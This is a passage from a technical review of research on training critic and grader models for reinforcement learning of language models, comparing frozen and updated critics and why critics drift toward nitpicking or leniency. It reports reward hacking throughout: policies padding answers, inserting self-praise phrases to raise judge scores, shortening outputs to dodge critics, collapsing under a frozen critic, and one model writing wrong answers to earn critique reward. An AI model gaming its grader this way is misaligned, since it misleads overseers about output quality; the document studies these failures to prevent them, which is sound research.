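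The rate could also rise simply because the policy makes fewer real gains while the grader keeps making its usual mistakes. But scores on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, support the same conclusion. Under the weak grader, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong grader, it was still improving at the end, at 0.316. The pattern held for medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

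In about a third of the false credits, a criterion required two things and the grader passed an answer that had only one. For example, a grader checking a biography for Einstein's date and place of birth might pass a draft that gives only the date. In other cases the grader inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy was exploiting the same weaknesses more, not finding new kinds.

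### RLAC: biographies

A stronger frozen grader therefore makes exploitation rarer but doesn't eliminate it. The other option is to update the critic. In all eight of Li and colleagues' comparisons, updated critics beat frozen ones, but the scores don't show whether the policy exploited the frozen critics or just improved until their advice no longer helped. *RLAC* looks at this question more closely.

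In the biography game, which checks the critic's accusations against Wikipedia, Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The policy and the critic started as copies of the same model, and the critic made four accusations against each draft to generate its own training data.

With eight-billion-parameter models, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports first dipped from 0.653 to 0.641 and then rose to 0.889. Wu and colleagues attribute the dip to an undertrained critic, whose early accusations were often trivial or wrong, so whether a draft survived depended little on its accuracy. That is plausible, but a fall of 0.012 on 50 test people is small enough to be chance, while the later rise is too large for that. False claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 3.0, and true ones increased from 22.5 to 24.3.

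A rival method that checked every claim in every draft reached 0.867 and needed 439,000 lookups, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training against ArmoRM, a frozen general-purpose reward model, reached only 0.723. That policy also moved far from its starting point, but its accuracy improved much less. The comparison with ArmoRM isn't quite fair to frozen critics, though, because ArmoRM had no lookups.

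The direct test of freezing used four-billion-parameter models and kept everything else the same. Another version kept the game but replaced the lookup's verdicts with random labels.

| Version | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

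The policy trained with the frozen critic did slightly better on the headline measure, but it did so by making fewer claims, about 21.5 per biography, compared with 26.4 under the updated critic and 31.7 before training. A draft with fewer claims gives the critic less to challenge, so Wu and colleagues regard the frozen critic's score as inflated.

Whether the longer biographies are better depends on how much harm a false claim does. The policy trained with the updated critic makes 3.8 more true claims and 1.1 more false ones than the policy trained with the frozen critic. A reader who thinks one false claim does more harm than three or four true ones do good should prefer the policy trained with the frozen critic.

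The accusations are a clearer sign of exploitation. By round 16, the lookup cleared about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic flagged. About 82% of all claims in that version's test biographies were true, so a critic that picked claims at random would have done about as well. The updated critic found a false claim in about 40% of its attempts, compared with about 18% for a random choice. This comparison is rough because the accusations and the test biographies may not cover the same people, but it suggests that the frozen critic had become almost useless, while the updated one could still pick out false claims.

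Training the critic on random labels left the policy slightly below its starting point, so updating the critic doesn't help when its labels are uninformative. Freezing the critic did far less damage than corrupting the lookup.

### RLAC: programs

Wu and colleagues ran the same game on programming problems. The critic writes an input that it predicts the program will mishandle. The outside check runs the program and a reference solution on that input, and the critic wins if the outputs differ.

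Over three rounds, a frozen critic's detection rate (the share of its test inputs that expose a real error) fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the updated critic ended up writing slightly better programs, so a rise in correct programs, which would lower even a perfect critic's rate somewhat, can't easily explain the gap. The frozen critic's tests had narrowed to minor variations on earlier ones, and the policy avoided them by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

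The benefit to the policy was small. The starting model solved 91.5% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The policy trained against a frozen critic solved 92.1%, and the one trained against an updated critic solved 93.3%, a difference of about two problems. Training the same starting model against a frozen reward model, which had been trained on some 300,000 pairs of programs, lowered its HumanEval score to 89.0%, about four problems fewer, but raised its average over all the benchmarks by 0.2 points. RLAC raised that average by 1.5 points, from 55.1 to 56.6.

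In the code experiment, the evidence that a frozen critic becomes less reliable is stronger than the evidence that updating it improves the policy. Three rounds may be too few for a difference in the policies to build up.

### Cooper: updating with a precise rule

In mathematics, a frozen critic has failed much more severely. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic that reads a problem, the known answer and a solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. The critic correctly judged 89.4% of the solutions in a separate test set, more than several larger models did. *Cooper* then froze the critic and used its score as the reward for a policy of the same size.

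Around step 120, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, fell from 54.6% before training to 29.7% at the end. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 54.6% to 29.2%. The paper gives the final average as 38.91%, which does not match its five scores. A policy built on a different one-billion-parameter model fell from 38.5% to 24.8%.

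Cooper prevents this by updating the critic at every step:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the critic scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, compares each final answer with the known one. The method picks one solution that the program accepts as the good example.
3. An assistant model rewrites the good example so that it arrives at a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
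4. The critic's update minimises −log σ(score of good example − score of bad example), which widens the gap between the two.

The method works because the rule is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. In a test on 1,098 solutions, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. It missed 37% of the 549 correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse answers in unusual formats. A policy trained on this rule would get no reward for many correct solutions, but the solutions the rule accepts are reliable positive examples for the critic.

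With the updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy averaged 58.0% on the five benchmarks, compared with 57.5% when Math-Verify alone supplied the reward. For the other base model, the averages were 42.7% and 42.2%. Cooper is therefore good evidence that updating the critic can prevent a collapse, but it does little to show that a trained critic is needed where a rule like Math-Verify is available.

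The critic's accuracy on its test set stayed within about half a point of 89.7% throughout the run. Updating the critic prevented collapse and allowed steady progress, but it didn't make the critic noticeably better at judging ordinary solutions. Accuracy on a fixed test set seems to be a poor measure of how exploitable a critic is, because the test set doesn't contain the strange answers that a policy finds during training.

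It is less clear how the updates stopped the exploits. The bad examples are rewrites of good solutions, so the critic is never trained on the policy's own high-scoring mistakes labelled as mistakes. Perhaps continual training on comparing final answers was enough. Or perhaps no exploit lasted long enough for the policy to build on it, because the critic kept changing. Hong and colleagues did not run a test that would separate these explanations.

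A rule can also limit exploitation without any change to the critic. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a policy to predict what a computer system will return after a given action. A language model judges the predictions, and the policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the prediction more accurate. The team combined the judge's scores with scores from executable checks in a nine-to-one ratio. They also instructed the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so self-praise there no longer raised the score. These measures reduce how much the policy can gain from an exploit, but it can still use self-praise to raise its score on content that can't be graded by exact match.

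### Learning from a teacher's answers

A critic can learn from examples to grade open-ended chat replies, even though no rule can grade them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trained small models to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using only the text of its answers. The critic, which the paper calls a discriminator, learns to score the teacher's answer above the policy's, and the policy's only reward is the critic's score. The teacher's answers are an outside check because neither the policy nor the critic can alter them.

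For the frozen version, they warmed up the policy on the teacher's answers, trained a critic on the policy's outputs for two passes through the data, then froze the critic and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word pieces), while the teacher's averaged about 330. This looks like the length exploit that Gao and colleagues describe. With an updated critic, the answers did not grow this way.

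Ye and colleagues describe the updated version as stable over thousands of steps. Their schedule gives a full run about 2,400 steps, of which the first third is warm-up, leaving roughly 1,600 steps of competition. That is still about five times as long as the frozen critic lasted. Answers did get somewhat longer, with a seven-billion-parameter policy averaging 414 tokens after training, up from 345 before. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the final lengths are not independent evidence of stability. The training curves are better evidence, but they track length and not quality.

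Updating the critic does not guarantee that exploitation stops. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of training on fresh preference data also "tank" after a number of batches. Its own method, which alternates updates to the reward model and the policy, still needed an extra correction, called an "affirmative nudge", to perform well. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found that in the teacher-imitation game, a critic updated only on the newest answers can forget old failures, which lets the policy return to them. Filling half of each critic batch with earlier answers improved the policy's results by one to two percentage points.

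### One lasting exploit or many short ones

If updating the critic works, exploits should appear and then fade as the reward adjusts to them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) followed individual exploits through training and found this pattern. It kept the reward model frozen and updated a list of penalties alongside it, which has much the same effect as updating a critic.

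Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above their group's average. It can add one habit to the list each time. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the policy receives

reward = frozen critic's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the answer.

A habit comes off the list once it no longer turns up in a step's answers.

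Without penalties, a policy trained as a clinical counsellor began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none. Another policy, trained to write stories, put the word "galactic" into nearly all of them whatever the prompt. A policy trained with Bou and colleagues' frozen critic did much the same with microplastics in oysters. When Baldo and colleagues used penalties, "Okay" spread as before until a penalty named it. The counselling policy's list of penalised habits grew to 20 over 200 steps. Some of the rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being listed, while the most common persisted at low rates to the end.

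On an outside benchmark of counselling conversations, the policy without penalties peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. Story-writing scores followed the same pattern, falling from 58.9 to 56.0 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.8 with them. The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller, but did not eliminate it. An exploit still raises the policy's reward until the language model detects it, and a sample of 32 answers will miss a habit that is rare or hard to describe.

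Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found and froze it again, but the policy exploited the retrained model too. Retraining once fixes the known exploits, but the policy can still find others, so the updates must continue throughout the policy's training.

Gao and colleagues worked out how much repeated updating could gain in theory. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal stretches, and the critic is retrained on fresh labels before each one. If every stretch follows the reinforcement learning curve from its beginning, the total is

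k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

With k stretches, the gain over a single frozen critic is b·d·log k. This is 2.3bd for ten stretches and 4.6bd for a hundred, so each further retraining adds less. In the best-of-n example, the same reasoning gives a quality of 5 at d = 10, from two stretches that each gain 2.5. With a critic frozen at the start, quality at that distance would have been zero.

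This calculation assumes that each new critic is as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the original policy. That may be optimistic, since a capable policy's errors are often harder to see. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short stretches and did not test it experimentally. Even if the formula holds, it leaves *a* unchanged, so retraining does not recover the part of each gain that is lost to noise.

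### Errors that the outside check shares

The calculation also assumes the fresh labels are correct. If the check that produces them makes errors, updating passes those errors on to the critic.

The programming version of RLAC shows how this could happen. The problem set had no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that did well on the problem set's own tests. One of the policies they trained started from the same model. Suppose the reference solution and the policy's program both mishandle an empty list in the same way. If the critic finds the bug and submits an empty list, the two outputs match and the critic loses. After a few such losses it learns to stop trying empty lists, whereas a frozen critic would at least keep trying them.

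The same would happen in the biography game if Wikipedia had a date wrong, because the critic would lose its reward every time it flagged that date. In Cooper, the 4% of accepted solutions that are wrong can enter the critic's training as good examples. Nobody has measured how much these errors accumulate over a long run. Cooper's critic kept its accuracy over ten passes through the data, so errors at that rate may not matter much.

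Gaps in the definition of a good answer can do more damage than wrong labels. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained under their strong grader with the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

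The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A policy can collect most of that credit by writing more. Updating the grader to apply such a rubric perfectly would not help, because the panel models were already applying it when they preferred the worse answers.

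## Why do critics drift toward nitpicking or leniency?

Suppose a critic reads 100 biographies. It flags 80% of those that contain a false claim (its detection rate) and 20% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). If half the biographies are flawed, the critic raises 40 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 80% of its flags are right. Then the policy improves until only 10 in 100 biographies are flawed. The critic has not changed, but it now flags 8 flawed biographies and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of its flags are right.

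If the critic earns a point for every correct verdict, its best strategy has changed as well.

| Biographies that are flawed | Flags that are right | Accuracy of the critic's own verdicts | Accuracy if it passes everything | Accuracy if it flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 80% | 90% | 10% |

When 10% of the biographies are flawed, a critic can score 90% by passing all of them, while its own verdicts score only 80%. An accuracy reward therefore pushes it toward leniency, which means passing nearly everything. When 90% are flawed, as at the start of training on hard problems, the same reward pushes it toward nitpicking, which means flagging trivial or invented faults. The critic's own verdicts score higher than either passing or flagging everything only when between 20% and 80% of the biographies are flawed.

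Rewarding a critic for each complaint that the outside check accepts, without penalising rejected ones, favours nitpicking whatever share of answers is flawed. If ten of 100 biographies are flawed, flagging all 100 earns ten points instead of eight but raises 90 false alarms. More generally, a critic that earns *a* for a correct flag and *b* for a correct pass maximises its expected reward by flagging an answer when the probability of a flaw exceeds b/(a + b). This threshold is 50% when the two rewards are equal and zero when correct passes earn nothing.

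A critic that passes everything or flags everything is useless to the policy. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed biographies and 20% of sound ones, and a biography earns 1 when it passes. Sound biographies then earn 0.8 on average and flawed ones 0.2. The gap is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is zero at both extremes. RARO's critic, which ended up calling every pair a tie, had the same effect. The gap does not depend on how many biographies are flawed. If flawed biographies become so rare that only 31% of the critic's flags are right, it still separates sound biographies from flawed ones as well as before. The damage comes when the critic's own reward pushes it to stop distinguishing them.

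### Rewarding the critic through the revision

A changing policy is not necessary for this drift. *Critique-RL* found it while the policy stayed fixed throughout the critic's training. The policy drafts a solution to a maths problem, the critic comments, and the policy revises. In preliminary tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Xi and colleagues tried three rewards for a three-billion-parameter critic:

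- 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong
- the change in correctness, which is 1 for a fixed answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise
- a correction reward of 1 for fixing a wrong draft, 0.2 for leaving a right one right, and 0 if the revision is wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so the policy spoiled fewer right drafts but fixed few additional wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the policy fixed more wrong drafts but didn't spoil fewer right ones. Under each reward, the critic became better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

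It makes sense that the first two rewards failed in the same way. They differ only in a term for whether the draft was right, which no critique can change, so they rank the possible critiques of any given draft identically. The correction reward ranks them differently. Suppose a draft has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and an objection would lead the policy to fix 30% of wrong drafts and spoil 20% of right ones. Under the first two rewards, objecting gains 0.10 on average and loses 0.13, so the critic earns more by approving the draft. Under the correction reward, the penalty for spoiling a right draft is only 0.2, so the expected loss falls to about 0.03 and the critic earns more by objecting.

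The remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the draft matches the answer key, and the revision doesn't count. The second stage also rewards a correct revision, gives the verdict reward a lower weight, and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The verdict's weight is 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in the appendix. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the three-billion-parameter models gave these results.

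| Critic | Correct verdicts on drafts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Trained on example critiques only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After the first stage | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After the second stage | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Second stage without the verdict reward and KL penalty | 77.7% | 47.3% |

The first stage taught the critic to judge, and the second helped it use that skill to improve revisions further. Without the verdict reward and the KL penalty, the second stage made the critic's judgment slightly worse. The drop was larger on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, where the share of correct verdicts fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. The first stage, which trained the critic only on examples, accounted for 7.3 of the 11.7 points by which answers eventually improved.

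The first row of verdicts is also weaker than it looks. The policy got 63.1% of its drafts wrong, so a critic that flagged every draft would have scored 63.1%, only about three points below the score of the critic trained on examples.

A change of policy can make the same kind of critic much too lenient. Xi and colleagues paired their seven-billion-parameter critics with a stronger reasoning model on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that were not in the training data. That model was right only 21.6% of the time, so a critic that flagged every draft as wrong would have given the correct verdict on 78.4% of them. The critic trained on examples gave the correct verdict on only 24.4%. It caught at most 31% of the wrong drafts, and that upper bound assumes it misjudged every right one. The two-stage critic gave the correct verdict on 51.1%, which is still worse than flagging everything.

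### Paying to keep right answers right

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a similar reward to train the policy's response to criticism, without training a critic. The policy answers a science question and then receives a template that opposes the answer, supports it or asks for a check. The template contains no information about the solution, so the policy can't learn to follow its tone. The reward for the second answer is 1.0 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 0.6 if it keeps a right one, −0.1 if it stays wrong and −1.0 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

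The payments in both methods imply how many fixes have to make up for each spoiled answer before encouraging more changes pays.

| Reward | Gain from fixing a wrong answer | Loss from spoiling a right one | Fixes needed per spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right revision, *Critique-RL* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in correctness, *Critique-RL* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correction reward, *Critique-RL* | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
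| *ReCrit* | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.45 |

ReCrit is therefore the most conservative of these rewards, but it still produced many more corrections. When a nine-billion-parameter policy was rewarded only for its final answer, its second answers were 0.17 percentage points more accurate than its first, averaged over three science benchmarks. A reward that distinguished the four outcomes raised this gain to 4.21 points, and adjusting the weights raised it to 5.10. This is probably because GRPO compared attempts that began with different first answers, and a final-answer reward gives the same reward for correcting an error as for repeating a correct answer.

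The results were sensitive to the size of the small penalty for staying wrong. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of questions that the policy fixed from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, the policy spoiled more right answers, as expected when the break-even point falls to 1.14 fixes. It also fixed far fewer wrong answers, which the lower break-even point does not explain.

Rewarding a repaired answer with 1.0 and one that was right from the start with 0.6 creates another risk, because the policy could get more reward by making its first answer wrong. Xu and colleagues direct the update mainly at the second answer, which should limit this. First-answer accuracy fell by about one point with the four-billion-parameter policy and rose by about one point with the larger one, so there is no clear sign that the policy learned to get first answers wrong.

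### When the same model writes and judges the answers

When answering and critiquing train together, the share of right answers moves during the run and takes the critic's incentive with it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, worked out the effect for a single model that does both jobs. It earns 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0.7 for a correct verdict on one of its earlier answers. If *s* is the share of answers that are right, P₁ the share of right answers that the critic passes, and P₂ its detection rate, the average reward for a verdict is

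0.7 × [ s·P₁ + (1 − s)·P₂ ].

Over a few steps of training, flagging more answers raises P₂ and lowers P₁ by roughly the same amount, so Yang and colleagues treat P₁ + P₂ as fixed over those steps. Moving a little from P₁ to P₂ then changes the reward in proportion to 1 − 2*s*, where *s* is the share of answers that are right. This favours more flagging whenever *s* is below one half. With a seven-billion-parameter model, *s* was about 0.1 early in training and 0.45 late, so 1 − 2*s* fell from 0.8 to 0.1. The pressure toward nitpicking weakened but never reversed. On easier problems, *s* would pass one half and the pressure would turn toward leniency.

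One remedy is to give larger rewards for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of answer. Yang and colleagues give a reward of 0.35/*s* for passing a right answer and 0.35/(1 − *s*) for flagging a wrong one, where *s* is the share of answers that are right. At *s* = 0.1, the rewards are 3.5 and 0.39. For any *s*, a critic that passes everything or flags everything averages 0.35, while one that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones averages 0.56. The other remedy is to balance the data by keeping one right and one wrong answer to each problem and dropping problems whose answers were all right or all wrong.

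On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the critic's verdicts were correct 74.9% of the time with neither remedy, 77.4% with adjusted rewards and 78.6% with balanced data. The accuracy of the model's own answers also rose, from 57.3% with neither remedy to 58.0% with adjusted rewards and 59.3% with balanced data. Balancing also removes problems that are too hard or too easy for the model to learn much from, so its advantage over adjusted rewards may not come from the balance alone.

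Researchers can also steer a critic deliberately by making small changes to its rewards. When Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for a correct flag and 0.6 for a correct pass, the threshold for flagging an answer fell from a 50% chance of error to 43%. A larger share of the answers the critic passed were correct, but it passed fewer of the correct answers. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect.

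A model that writes the answers it judges can also change *s*. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model only on its critiques while it kept writing new answers to judge. It drifted into writing wrong answers and labelling every answer as wrong, which earns the full reward with very little skill. Training on a fixed set of answers prevented this, and so did rewarding right answers in the same run, because the model then lost its reward for answering when it wrote wrong answers.

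*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the policy and the critic. The policy fills in a line of a US tax form, and the critic either objects, with a claim, an argument and evidence, or stays silent. The critic earns a reward of 1 for staying silent on a right entry, just as it does for objecting to a wrong one. Co-training reduced the share of all lines where the critic missed an error from 55.3% to 37.2%, and raised the share where it silently accepted a right entry from 27.4% to 42.4%.

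Part of this change comes from the policy making fewer errors. Based on the reported outcomes, the critic detected between 14% and 24% of errors before training and between 31% and 35% afterwards, while its false-alarm rate ended no higher than about 8%. The critic began very lenient and became less so without starting to nitpick, but it still missed about two errors in three. Over half the entries were wrong even at the end, so the leniency can't be explained by errors being rare. More likely, the critic could not recognise most of them. The critic's objections also often led to no repair. On test forms, the larger system got 57% of lines right, compared with 55% for the best method that trained the policy alone.

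### Finding more bugs or inventing fewer

A written critique can list several faults, so a critic can also raise its chance of naming a real one by listing more. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CriticGPT, an early code critic from OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then rated several critiques of each program. They recorded whether each critique caught the bug and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and its scores were used to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

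Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning alone made the critic more precise, but on naturally occurring bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose the balance after training:

1. The critic has to start a comment by quoting a passage of the program. It writes four continuations.
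2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another forced comment, for four rounds in all, which yields 28 critiques.
4. The search picks the critique with the highest value of reward-model score + λ × number of comments.

A larger λ selects longer critiques, which find more real problems but also invent more. The four settings McAleese and colleagues tested gave between two and five comments on average. Programmers who edited the critic's comments, mostly by deleting some, produced critiques with fewer invented problems than any search setting at the same level of thoroughness. OpenAI reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs, partly because they had fewer nitpicks. The paper's abstract gives the same figure for a comparison with human critiques. McAleese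 and colleagues still describe CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as quite high.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. In 24% of the cases where the critic raised a problem, a second reviewer agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic was useful, but second reviewers did not consider about three quarters of its complaints serious. The result is much like that for the biographies when only one in ten is flawed.

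McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would train the best policy. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, returned to the question with a code reviewer that OpenAI had deployed. They judge a comment by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 5 units of work, checking any comment takes 1, and a false alarm wastes another 2. A comment with an 80% chance of being right then saves 2.6 units on average. At 31%, it adds 0.83 units of work, and programmers would do better to turn the reviewer off. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though an ignored comment is not necessarily wrong.

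Trębacz and colleagues consider an over-sensitive critic acceptable for training, because no person has to read the false alarms. The biography example only partly supports this. The policy learns from the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a random false alarm weakens training as much as a random miss. The case for over-sensitivity is stronger when the policy can exploit the misses, because training then makes the missed errors more common. But systematic false alarms also shape the policy, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it may learn an overly cautious or stylised way of writing that frustrates users. They train the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

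### Right verdicts for invented reasons

Balancing right and wrong answers doesn't ensure that the faults a critic names are real. A policy that guesses the answer to a maths problem will almost always be wrong, but a critic that guesses whether an answer is right will be correct half the time. Rewarding only the verdict therefore reinforces many critiques whose reasoning is false, which Yang and colleagues describe as a noisy reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models seldom reached the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning, but frequently picked the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique. When they picked the worse answer, the critique was almost always flawed too, so the noise comes mainly from rewarding flawed critiques, and few good ones go unrewarded.

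*R-Align* (2026) examined two judge models on three benchmarks, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare their reasons with reference judgments. One gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, and the other for 20% to 40%. The judge that gave unsound reasons more often was also a less effective reward for training a policy.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by testing each critique on a revision. If the policy's revised answer is right, the critic earns an extra 0.7 for a verdict of "wrong" or an extra 0.1 for a verdict of "correct". This bonus improved both the answers and the verdicts on MATH-500. As they define it, however, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the original answer was wrong. If the critic falsely flags a right answer and the policy ignores the objection, the critic still earns 0.7, only slightly less than the 0.8 for correctly passing the answer. With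 the illustrative rates used earlier (30% of wrong answers fixed and 20% of right ones spoiled), flagging has the higher expected reward once the chance of an error exceeds about 21%, compared with 50% without the bonus. The bonus may therefore reduce noise but push the critic toward nitpicking.

The alternative is to grade critics' reasons directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared critics' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, two models compared sets of adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, and both chose the right set. The experts had listed four points, including that one set never named the product and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 found three of the four, while the smaller o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised the winning set's emojis and labels, and listed "Under 100 Characters" as a strength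 without counting the characters.

Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone lowered agreement with the experts' reasons. They multiplied the verdict reward, which is 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons. To compute this score, they go down the critic's list and, at each reason that matches an expert's, take the share of reasons so far that match. They then add these shares and divide by the number of expert reasons. If there are four expert reasons and the critic lists a match, a miss and then two more matches, it scores (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.60. Putting the miss first lowers this to 0.48. Training with the combined reward raised agreement from 25% to 37%, close to the roughly 40% of the best models they tested.

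The reward discourages correct verdicts that lack a good reason, but it doesn't penalize unmatched criticisms at the end of the list. A critic could name the real faults first and then add any number of nitpicks, some of which might match by luck.

### Checking the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, check every fault that the critic names. Their critic reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, it earned

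1 − |its score − the experts' score|

as long as it kept to the required format. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the experts give it 0. A critic that gives it 0 because "the base case is missing", when the base case is there, earns the full reward. On flawed proofs, nothing in this reward distinguishes a real fault from an invented one.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the first critic's analysis, and it scores the analysis by whether the named faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses to train it. The first critic's reward became

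format × score agreement × the second critic's score,

so the invented base case now earns nothing. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second critic supplied those quality ratings as well as part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that exploit its errors. Ratings by experts would have been stronger evidence.

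When the policy had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it was lenient and tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made the assessment worth 24% of the policy's reward and the proof 76%. A policy that writes a worthless proof and describes its faults accurately earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns 0. A correct proof earns at least 0.76, so the policy has no incentive to write bad proofs in order to criticise them, unlike in Yang and colleagues' critique-only training.

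Checking the complaints also makes it practical to run a critic many times. Suppose a critic detects a subtle flaw 30% of the time. If its errors are independent, at least one of eight readings will catch the flaw 94% of the time. But with a false-alarm rate of 20%, at least one of eight readings will also flag a sound proof 83% of the time. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the second check several times on each complaint and kept the complaints that a majority of the checks confirmed. They gave a proof the lowest score from any reading if enough confirmed complaints supported that score, and full marks if no complaint was confirmed. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

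In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones for new proofs. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no error rate. Repeated readings by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. If the model never notices a flaw, further readings won't help, and the proof will receive full marks.

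## What happens when one side is too strong, or both find an easy reward?

Suppose a critic finds the error in 99 of every 100 flawed biographies, and the policy can't yet write a flawless one. Almost every draft then earns 0, whether it contains one false claim or twelve, so the policy gets no more reward for the better draft. GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If each draft passes with probability p, independently of the others, a group of eight contains both a pass and a failure with probability

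1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This probability is 99% when p is one half, 57% when p is 10% and 8% when p is 1%. Writing 64 drafts per person instead of eight would raise the 8% to 47%, but would take eight times as much compute. The critic also learns little, because nearly all its accusations succeed.

The KL penalty still acts when the rewards stop differing. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 190 maths problems, each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. On these problems the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. A long one-sided period could therefore pull a model back toward its reference and undo some earlier learning. *COPO* (2025) discusses a common remedy, from a method called DAPO, which drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This keeps those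 groups from diluting the batch, but it doesn't make the two sides more evenly matched.

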